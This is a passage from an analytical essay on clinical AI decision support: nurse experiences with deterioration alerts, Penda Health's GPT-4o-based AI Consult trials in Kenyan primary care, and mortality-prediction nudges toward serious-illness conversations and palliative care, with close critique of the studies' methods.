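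Even a random sample of 202 nurses would give the 38% a margin of error of about seven points either way. TechTarget doesn't say how Black Book chose its participants, and nurses who are angry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. A research firm also benefits from a striking headline. And the 38% refers to AI in general, so it doesn't show whether a hospital's nurses would feel safe ignoring a deterioration alert.

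In the survey, 52% of nurses said they had changed the timing of documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. This could affect the alerts, because the Epic index uses vital signs and nursing assessments from the record, and the algorithm in the 74-unit trial used nurses' documentation. If a nurse waits to enter a worrying reading until she has time to deal with the consequences, the alert reaches the response team later. The survey doesn't show that nurses delay such readings, but they have a reason to if their hospital uses timestamps to judge their performance as well as to predict which patients will deteriorate.

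*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes the same working day from the nurses' point of view. The November report, published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation openly critical of the AI industry, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real ones. A virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, interrupts her while she is with one patient and sends her to another who might fall. She could find nobody with the authority to override the scheduling software that put her on the shift. The report draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. Focus groups are good for finding problems that managers haven't thought of, but they can't show how common those problems are, and a shift that combines several nurses' experiences can easily be worse than any real one.

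Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. They cite a survey by the union National Nurses United, which said in a May 2024 press release that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". A union can reach nurses who wouldn't speak frankly to their managers. It also negotiates over staffing, which gives it a reason to publicise complaints about software that might replace or monitor its members. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the union wants to change than of how all nurses feel.

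Researchers with neither of these interests found milder, mixed views in Egypt. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence and the Association Between Clinical Decision‐Making*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care nurses, who said AI tools could help with alerts and communication but worried about trust and over-reliance. In a separate questionnaire, 210 nurses reported how often necessary care was late or left undone. The researchers could not establish whether AI affected this, or whether alerts in particular crowd out other care, because they had no records of how often the nurses used the tools and recruited whoever was conveniently available.

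Hospital leaders make a serious case for the alerts. Because the index uses the whole record, it can pick out patients who don't yet have low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or other obvious signs, according to Becker's Hospital Review. "It's like the machine is rounding on you constantly," Anderson told the publication. No nurse with several patients can recheck 31 items for each of them every 15 minutes. Anderson also says communication and advice from front-line clinicians were a big factor in the rollout's success. AONL's news item presents the fall in deaths as the programme's achievement, without mentioning the nursing time it requires.

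Much of the disagreement may depend on who chose the tool. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed software that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who now runs the hospital's digital work, told Scientific American that many staff use it, partly because the nurse who proposed it trains her colleagues herself. Nurses can also act on its predictions at once, whereas Beebe complained that BioButton's alerts were too vague to be useful.

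### When a nurse refuses

Adam Hart, a hospital nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about a shift when he was helping out in the emergency department. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to take the patient's vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead, but he refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

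The alert reached Hart as an instruction from a colleague. To reject it, he had to defy the person running his shift, whereas Mrs Adler's resident could choose a reason from a menu. Even a nurse who is sure the software is wrong may give in to that pressure. Automation bias is a poor description of that mistake, since she never believed the alert was right.

This is Hart's account. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. Hart's patient was lucky that a doctor happened to be within earshot, though nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Sepsis kills quickly, and a nurse who holds back treatment can also be wrong, so a hospital that let every nurse ignore every alert would eventually lose a patient.

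Existing protections often don't apply when a nurse is responding to an alert. The union contract at UC Davis Health allowed Beebe to request a formal discussion with management before the BioButton arrived. That gives nurses some influence over which products the hospital adopts, but it doesn't help a nurse at the bedside who thinks an alert is wrong. RWJBarnabas Health wrote formal guidelines for the Epic index with its lawyers. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the guidelines emphasise that AI should not replace physicians' own assessments. Nurses need the same assurance, because they often have to carry out the work that an alert triggers.

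A more useful rule would let a nurse pause the action an alert calls for if she gives a reason and calls a physician, who must decide within a few minutes. This would protect the patient from a wrong alert and, to some extent, from a mistaken nurse. The hospital would also have to record these pauses without counting them against anyone. In the Black Book survey, 33% of nurses said they were less willing to report a near miss. If nurses don't report cases like Hart's, the hospital won't learn that its sepsis protocol needs an exception for patients on dialysis.

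## A background adviser in Kenyan primary care

Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then often see patients with no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, employs more than 100 of them. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes while the patient is still in the room. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has just written, unlike a deterioration alert, which warns staff about a patient. It interrupts her only for serious concerns. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested it in live care and reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

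### When the software speaks up

In one visit that Korom and colleagues reproduce, the clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis in a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and the antibiotic metronidazole. During a visit, the software sends the record to the model each time the clinician leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

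- Green appears as a checkmark and requires nothing.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that she has to view and acknowledge before she can continue.

The metronidazole prescription triggered a red pop-up because nothing in the record suggested a parasite. The clinician deleted the prescription, though she could have acknowledged the warning and kept the drug. The model checks the record again after any change, so a red warning usually turns yellow or green once the clinician has dealt with the problem.

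Yellow signals can matter too. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow box appeared with a note about his fast heart rate and an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The heart rate was already in the record and Njeri found the murmur herself, but she says that without the alert she would have sent him home.

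Penda had to experiment with the timing. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Clinicians who saw no green checkmark waited in case a warning was coming. Red alerts about incomplete histories came so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. There was no score to adjust, so it rewrote the instructions and examples in the model's prompt.

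An earlier version ran only when the clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months in 2024, and warned that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool they have to activate. The background version runs whether or not the clinician chooses to use it.

The earlier version also gave some bad advice. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), while Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found none with harmful advice. At the physicians' rate, an audit of 100 cases would find no harmful advice about once in 3,000 attempts, so the reviewers probably applied different standards, or the advice had changed. Of the 115 harmful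 recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, although some may have matched what the clinician already planned. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's initial notes.

### Errors judged from the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

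A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They saw only the written record and scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Blinding the raters limits how far these ties could have affected the scores, and the team published its analysis code, but everyone in charge of the study had an interest in the result.

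The table's first two columns give approximate error rates from 1 March onwards, worked out from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of errors avoided. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction from 1 March | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) |
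| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) |

AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. The raters still found such an error in half of the visits with the software, so either care at these clinics is often poor or the raters were strict. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so the low agreement is not a strong reason to doubt the improvement.

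The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If every visit with AI Consult took an extra 3.4 minutes, Penda's clinicians would spend about 48 more minutes for each treatment error they avoided, although they would also avoid other errors in that time.

### The month when clinicians ignored the red

Penda ran the model silently for clinicians without access, so it knew which colours they would have seen. It could compare how often visits in each group were "left in red", meaning that the model's last response in at least one category was still red. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so the compulsory pop-up was hardly changing what clinicians did.

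Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good and began coaching in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the software, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and showed clinicians how they ranked among their peers. They also coached staff to write notes during the visit, because some had been documenting medicines after the patient had collected them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

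OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls this active deployment "crucial for uptake", and it probably was. However, the software also improved during the first month. Responses had been slow when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts had not always appeared. Clinicians were also getting used to the software. Most of the error reductions in the table grew after February, but the one for investigations shrank. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that only the change for history-taking is too large to be easily explained by chance.

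The study is therefore good evidence that installing the software was not enough, but much weaker evidence of how much the coaching added. Only the AI group was coached, and some of that coaching might have improved care without any AI. Penda had seen a similar improvement in 2019 and 2020, when simple rule-based reminders and a quality programme raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. To separate the effect of the coaching from that of the pop-ups, Penda could coach some clinicians once a week using their silent red alerts, without ever showing them a pop-up.

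Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate would lower the rank of those who rightly kept a diagnosis the AI had marked red. The physician raters found a meaningful error in 46% of diagnoses that ended in red, so more than half were acceptable. They also found errors in 34% of treatment plans that ended in green. On these figures, a better model could still help a good deal, although OpenAI says that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor".

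### Learning, or writing for the machine

In the AI group, the share of visits in which the model's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with AI Consult were avoiding some of the problems that trigger a red response before the model could flag them.

Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning. A clinician who has had three warnings about metronidazole for simple diarrhoea may stop prescribing it, and her next patient benefits even if the software is down. Some of the evidence supports this interpretation. First responses to both histories and treatment plans improved, and the physician raters, who had never heard of AI Consult, found fewer errors.

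But clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid warnings. Suppose a clinician always asks how often a child has vomited but rarely writes it down. After a few warnings she starts recording the answer, and the red warning disappears, but the child gets the same care he would have had before. Notes in the AI group were longer from the start, at about 500 characters against 400 in the other group, and reached 600 against 490 by the end. The physicians rating the care could not tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or only failed to record the answer, so their ratings would improve in both cases.

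GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings, and a 46.5% reduction in history-taking errors, compared with 31.8%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians who write records to get a good assessment from one OpenAI model will probably also get one from another.

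Both explanations are probably true, in different proportions for different errors. History scores are the easiest to improve just by writing more, while deleting an antibiotic changes the child's care. Better notes also have some value, because the next clinician to see the child will read them. Penda could learn more by hiding the colours from trained clinicians while the check keeps running silently, and by sending in actors with scripted symptoms and recording what clinicians ask and examine.

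### A trial without extra incentives

Four days after the rollout ended, a second study began in all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. They added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool.

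This team was more independent than the first. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or reporting. But Korom and Kiptinness, who are among the trial's authors, hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the software.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decisions, but the panel again judged what clinicians had written.

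Counts of specific decisions, which are harder to improve by writing more, barely changed. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, wrong malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

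The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases the panel thought the clinician's choice to follow or depart from the advice was unjustified, so it must have faulted many who followed it only in part. On this evidence, clinicians at Penda more often failed to follow good advice fully than followed bad advice, as the Swedish doctors looking at eardrums did.

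The timing of the trial may have hidden part of the software's effect. Many of the clinical officers had presumably taken part in the earlier rollout, so some of those without AI Consult had probably used it until a few days before the trial. If they had learned from it, they would have brought better habits into the comparison group and narrowed the difference between the two groups.

### What happened to the patients

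Neither study showed that patients did better. In the first, Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of the patients treated with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the prescription they wanted.

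Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, and Penda's reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. This is only modest reassurance, because staff can report only the problems they notice. Two of the reports concerned deaths. One was of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. A version running silently in the background logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination. The other was of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The model recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were not yet appearing reliably.

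In the later trial, the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of the others. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

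Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. That was optimistic, because the software comments on notes and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the trial's sponsor PATH, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda's clinics would see that many in about seven months at the rate of eligible visits recorded in the first study, but reaching them all by phone afterwards would be harder.

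## Predictions of death and default referrals to palliative care

Most people with cancer die without a recorded serious illness conversation, a talk about their prognosis and what they want from treatment. Doctors avoid the subject and misjudge how much time is left. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of their patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. Some US cancer clinics and hospitals now use predictions or risk scores to choose which patients should have this conversation or see a palliative care specialist. Palliative care treats symptoms such as pain and breathlessness, helps patients plan, and can be given alongside cancer treatment. These systems prompt doctors to do something they may have been putting off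 for months, whereas Penda's software commented on what a clinician had just written.

### A list on Thursday and a text in the morning

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics use a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying within 180 days of an appointment. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version built from the records of 26,525 patients. This version uses 559 items on age, sex, past diagnoses, laboratory results and heart tracings. Two of the strongest predictors are the latest level of albumin, a blood protein that is often low in serious illness, and the number of diagnosis codes for cancer that has spread. The method, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model doesn't estimate what the patient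 would want, though other software tries to.

A high risk of death doesn't always mean that this is the right week for the conversation. In a test before the first trial, clinicians at one practice looked at printed lists of patients whose predicted risk was at least 30%. Of the patients they assessed, they considered 58.8% suitable for a conversation. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others, so the clinicians must have based their judgments mostly on something else. They may have known, for example, that a patient had already talked about dying with her family doctor.

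The first trial took place in nine clinics between June and November 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinicians had already learned to use a guide for serious illness conversations. The prompts had three parts:

- Every Thursday, an email told the clinician how many conversations she had recorded in the past four weeks and compared her with her colleagues.
- The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week, chosen for their high predicted risk. Patients with a risk below 10% never appeared on it.
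- On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded her to consider a conversation. She could tick a box beforehand to stop the text, and the system sent none if she had recorded a conversation in the previous two months.

An oncologist who did nothing received the text message by default, but the conversation did not follow automatically. The patient might still go home having talked about nothing except the next scan.

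### Four times as many recorded conversations

None of the clinics had the prompts at first. Every four weeks, two more groups of clinics started using them, in random order, so the clinics still waiting could serve as a comparison. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks, by which time the trial included 20,506 patients.

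| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Encounters with other patients that led to a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died after a recorded conversation | 19.5% of deaths | 31.4% of deaths |
| Patients who received cancer drugs in their last 14 days | 10.4% of deaths | 7.5% of deaths |
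| Patients who entered a hospice before death | 59.6% of deaths | 60.6% of deaths |

The prompts clearly changed what oncologists did, or at least what they recorded. But more than two-thirds of the patients who died while the prompts were in use still had no recorded conversation.

The fourfold rise probably overstates the effect. The odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient were about 4.5 times as high with the prompts in the raw counts, but 2.6 times as high after adjustment for the clinic and the date. That adjusted increase would take a rate of 3.4% to only about 8%. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17, so the remaining 24 weeks had no simultaneous comparison. The last few weeks also fell in March and April 2020, when the pandemic gave oncologists and patients other reasons to talk about dying.

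The trial counted a conversation only if the clinician wrote a note using a particular template. It therefore missed good conversations recorded elsewhere, and a clinician could improve her number in Thursday's email just by filling in the template after the kind of conversations she had always had. Penda's clinicians had a similar incentive to write for the software. The trial did not measure what anyone said in the conversations or how patients felt afterwards.

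The evidence that the prompts changed treatment near death is mixed. Cancer drugs given in the last two weeks of life often take time and comfort from patients for little benefit, so US quality measures count them as a sign of poor care. Without the prompts, 24 patients (10.4%) received such treatment, and 72 (7.5%) did with them. These numbers are so small that the raw difference could easily be due to chance. The adjusted result is much stronger, with 75% lower odds (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%), but it depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the prompts from other changes over time. Among the high-risk patients, whom the texts were about, the share fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month and time spent in a hospice did not change significantly.

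The first trial can't show which part of the package worked. Peer comparison is the least likely, because clinicians had already been getting weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues for about a year, and kept getting them until their clinic switched to the new prompts. The new emails were worded differently, but the main additions were the patient list and the texts.

### Three questions for the patients

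*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the prompts would work better if patients were also prepared for the conversation. Text reminders to clinicians were already routine at the university's cancer centre, so clinicians in every group received them. The researchers randomly assigned 66 clinical teams to receive weekly peer comparisons or not, and separately randomised 4,450 high-risk patients to receive a three-question electronic questionnaire before their appointment or not.

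Over six months, clinicians recorded a conversation with 11.2% of patients in the group that had only the text reminders. Adding either peer comparison or the questionnaire alone barely changed this (11.5%). Adding both raised it to 14.1%, or about one more conversation for every 34 patients. The test for whether the two worked better together only just reached statistical significance, so another trial might well find no such benefit. Neither referrals to palliative care nor aggressive treatment near death changed significantly.

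It makes sense that both the patient and the doctor would need some preparation, because either can avoid the conversation. A patient who has just answered questions about her wishes may expect her doctor to mention them, and a doctor who has just seen her own low count may be more willing to raise them. But even in the best group, about 86% of these patients had no recorded conversation within six months. A fourth reminder probably won't help much if an oncologist has 15 minutes and a scan to explain.

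About half of the patients who were sent the questionnaire responded. Of these, 88.3% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Only 56 of the 2,267 patients in the questionnaire groups unsubscribed and eight reported concerns, but others who found the questions upsetting may have ignored them.

Given these answers, hospitals should be careful about how they measure success. If 62 in 100 patients would go through everything to live longer, a good conversation will sometimes lead to more treatment. A programme that counts only the chemotherapy it prevents would record that conversation as a failure, even if the patient got the care she wanted.

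### When silence sends the referral

In the Pennsylvania trials, nothing happened if an oncologist ignored the text. Tennessee Oncology, a network that cares for more than a third of the state's cancer patients, reversed this default. If an oncologist ignored its message for 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this in 15 clinics, seven randomly assigned to the new system and eight to usual care. The 562 patients had stage III or IV cancer of the lung or of a digestive organ other than the bowel. Every Sunday, software identified patients who had appointments in the coming week and scores high enough to qualify, and a member of the research staff checked their charts for errors. The oncologist then received a message explaining why the patient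 qualified. To stop the referral, the oncologist had to reply, and the message asked for a reason.

The software calculated the score without machine learning, by adding weighted points for risk factors taken from national palliative care guidelines. A patient with stage IV cancer needed only one point to qualify. Anyone with the guideline and the chart could have calculated the score by hand. The trial therefore provides good evidence about defaults but little about whether a sophisticated prediction of death would be a better way to select patients. The score was meant to measure the need for palliative care, which differs from the risk of dying soon. Someone in severe pain may need a specialist even if she will live for years.

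The 296 patients in the clinics with the default went through the following steps:

| Step | Patients remaining | Share of the 296 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for referral | 296 | 100% |
| Oncologist did not opt out | 265 | 89.5% |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 | 56.1% |
| Patient saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks | 130 | 43.9% |

In usual care, 22 of 266 patients (8.3%) saw a specialist. The gap of almost 36 points is far too large to be due to chance. For two years, both groups of clinics had been receiving reports that compared oncologists' referral rates, but these had evidently left plenty of room for improvement.

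Oncologists stopped 31 referrals, most often because the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough. Others thought it was too early or mentioned obstacles specific to the patient. Parikh and colleagues take the small number of opt-outs as a promising sign that clinicians accepted the system. They may be right, but an oncologist who was on holiday, hadn't read the message or didn't want to type a reason would also have let the referral through, and the data can't distinguish these cases from approval. Only opting out took effort, as it did for Mrs Adler's resident when she wanted to refuse a transfer.

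The default made the oncologist less of a gatekeeper, but patients still had to agree to a visit. The nurse coordinator introduced herself by phone, offered a visit using a fixed script and booked it if the patient agreed, with higher scores getting earlier appointments. Of the 265 patients whose oncologists had not opted out, 99 declined, more than three times the number of referrals the oncologists had stopped. Only four gave a reason. Two had their symptoms under control and two felt they already had too many appointments.

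The nurse's call may have mattered as much as the default. In usual care, an oncologist has to notice that a patient needs palliative care, bring up the subject, explain it and place the referral. The new system identified the patients and placed the referrals, and a nurse with a script and time to use it gave the explanation. The trial had no group in which the nurse phoned only after the oncologist had agreed, so it can't separate the effect of the call from that of the 48-hour rule. If such a group did almost as well, clinics could keep the nurse and ask for the oncologist's approval. But busy oncologists would probably leave many of those requests unanswered, which is the problem the default was supposed to solve.

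### More visits, but did patients feel better?

Among patients who died within the trial's 24 weeks of follow-up, 6 of 92 (6.5%) in the default group received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) in usual care. The difference is encouraging, but it is based on the 20 patients who received these drugs. The two groups had similar survival and similar shares of patients who entered a hospice less than three days before death.

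Quality of life did not measurably improve. On a scale from 0 to 56, the change over 24 weeks differed by half a point between the groups, in favour of usual care, and patients in the default group did not feel more heard and understood. Only 38 patients in the default group and 40 in usual care answered at 24 weeks, about half of those who had completed the first survey. The comparison was also no longer fully randomized, because it included only patients who had received palliative care from the default group, but a random selection of patients from usual care. The published confidence intervals and p-values for these results are inconsistent with each other, so it's hard to say how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

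Earlier trials of palliative care did find better quality of life, but they usually took place in university hospitals and involved more visits. In Tennessee, patients who saw a specialist typically went about three times during the study. A default referral can get patients to a first appointment, but it doesn't give specialists more time for follow-up visits. The system added only about 100 palliative care patients across the trial, which Parikh and colleagues present as manageable. A network that applied it to every cancer would need far more specialists. If patients had to wait two months for an appointment, the referral would be of little use to those with only that long to live.

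We can't conclude from these trials that a default works better than a prompt. Parikh and colleagues point out that treatment near death fell by 9.6 percentage points with the default in Tennessee and by 2.9 with the prompts in Pennsylvania, but the patients, the scores and the usual care were different, and both figures are uncertain. Oncologists in Pennsylvania were also prompted to have a difficult conversation themselves, whereas the Tennessee default let someone else arrange one. A fair comparison would give both groups the same list of patients and the same nurse, and change only what happens when the oncologist doesn't reply.

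### Doctors who disagree with the alert

Cancer clinics can plan conversations a week ahead, but a hospital may have only a few days. At BJC HealthCare, a St Louis hospital group, a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days, and the hospital doctor receives a message suggesting a conversation about the goals of care. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme identified 13,976 patients in eight hospitals over four years. Doctors responded to 93% of the messages. When a patient had no earlier conversation on record, 54% of the doctors who responded chose to start one and another 24% asked the palliative care team to do it.

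These doctors could also say that they disagreed with the prediction. In a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,830 alerts with doctors' responses. Doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts, more often when the patient was younger, was less severely ill or had certain diagnoses such as COVID-19. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* reports a much smaller pilot, in which hospital doctors agreed that all 42 patients in the alert group were at risk.

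The preprint then tested whether the doctors' judgment improved the prediction. The system sent an alert when a patient's predicted risk was at least 25%. The preprint compared two ways of narrowing down these patients: keeping only those whose doctor agreed with the alert, or only those with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Both did only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.55 to 0.57. The doctors' agreement picked out more of the patients who later died than the 50% threshold did, but also more who survived.

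This isn't quite a fair test of the doctors, because the software had already removed the patients who were obviously likely to survive, leaving the difficult cases. The doctors also gave their opinion after seeing the alert, so they may have anchored on it. Their agreement with 84% of the alerts could mean that the model was usually right, that it swayed the doctors, or that agreeing was the quickest response. A better test would ask doctors to estimate the patient's risk before showing them the model's estimate, as Rosbach's team did with pathologists.

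A prediction of death can also help make itself come true. Suppose a doctor accepts an alert, and the patient then decides against intensive care and dies within the month. The software will record a correct prediction, even if the patient would have survived with full treatment. She may still have made the right choice, if she preferred a shorter life without a ventilator. The more alerts change treatment, the less the later death rate shows whether the original estimates were right.

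### Why agreement isn't a cause

When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to record a conversation, refer the patient to palliative care and change her code status, the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation. The preprint concludes that agreement was "critical for prompting" these actions, but the data show only that agreement and the actions were associated.

The link between agreement and changes in code status could arise even if agreement had no effect. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 patients with alerts look frail at the bedside. Doctors agree with 95% of the alerts for these patients and 75% of the alerts for the other 600. Code status then changes for 40% of the frail-looking patients and 4% of the others, whether or not the doctor agreed with the alert.

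| Doctor's response | Frail patients | Other patients | Changes in code status | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 380 | 450 | 152 + 18 = 170 | 20% |
| Disagrees | 20 | 150 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8% |

Changes to resuscitation orders are more than twice as common after doctors click "agree", although the click itself had no effect, so persuading more doctors to click it would not change any orders. The real doctors may also have decided to discuss resuscitation before they answered the alert, in which case that decision led them to agree.

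The preprint tried to address this problem by weighting patients so that the two groups were similar on the characteristics used in the analysis. Weighting can correct for age or recorded severity of illness, but not for signs that a doctor notices and the record omits, such as a patient no longer being able to lift a cup. To find out whether agreement matters, researchers would have to change it, for example by giving a randomly chosen group of doctors a better explanation of the prediction and then comparing resuscitation orders for all their patients with those for all the other doctors' patients.

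An earlier study at the same hospital group shows that a raw association can be misleading. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 168 patients at a hospital with the alerts with 168 similar patients at three hospitals without them. Doctors recorded a conversation about goals of care with 60% of the first group and 16% of the second. When they left the hospital, 21% of the first group and 10% of the second had limits on resuscitation, including comfort care.

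But they had been about twice as common there before the alerts began, at 12% compared with 5%. After subtracting this earlier difference, the team found almost no effect on code status (odds ratio 1.04). The confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 3.95, so a large change in either direction is still possible. The effect on conversations remained after the same adjustment, with odds about five times as high.

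A large increase in advance care planning conversations may not change the rest of a patient's care. In *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024), a before-and-after study of 165 people in hospital with cancer, the share of stays with a documented conversation rose from 2.3% to 80.5% after a model began notifying doctors. Changes in code status, hospice referrals, intensive care and deaths did not differ between the periods. Perhaps most of the conversations confirmed existing plans, or perhaps doctors documented conversations quickly but were slow to act on them. The study was too small to rule out modest changes.

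### What the patient is told

The best argument for these systems is that without them, the conversation usually doesn't happen. In usual care in Pennsylvania, oncologists recorded a conversation at about one in 30 encounters with high-risk patients, although they had all taken the training. Research that Manz and colleagues cite links such conversations to less distress, and in one randomized trial a conversation guide reduced anxiety and depression. If an oncologist would otherwise wait until a patient is too confused to take part, a text message that embarrasses the oncologist into starting earlier could be a kindness to the patient.

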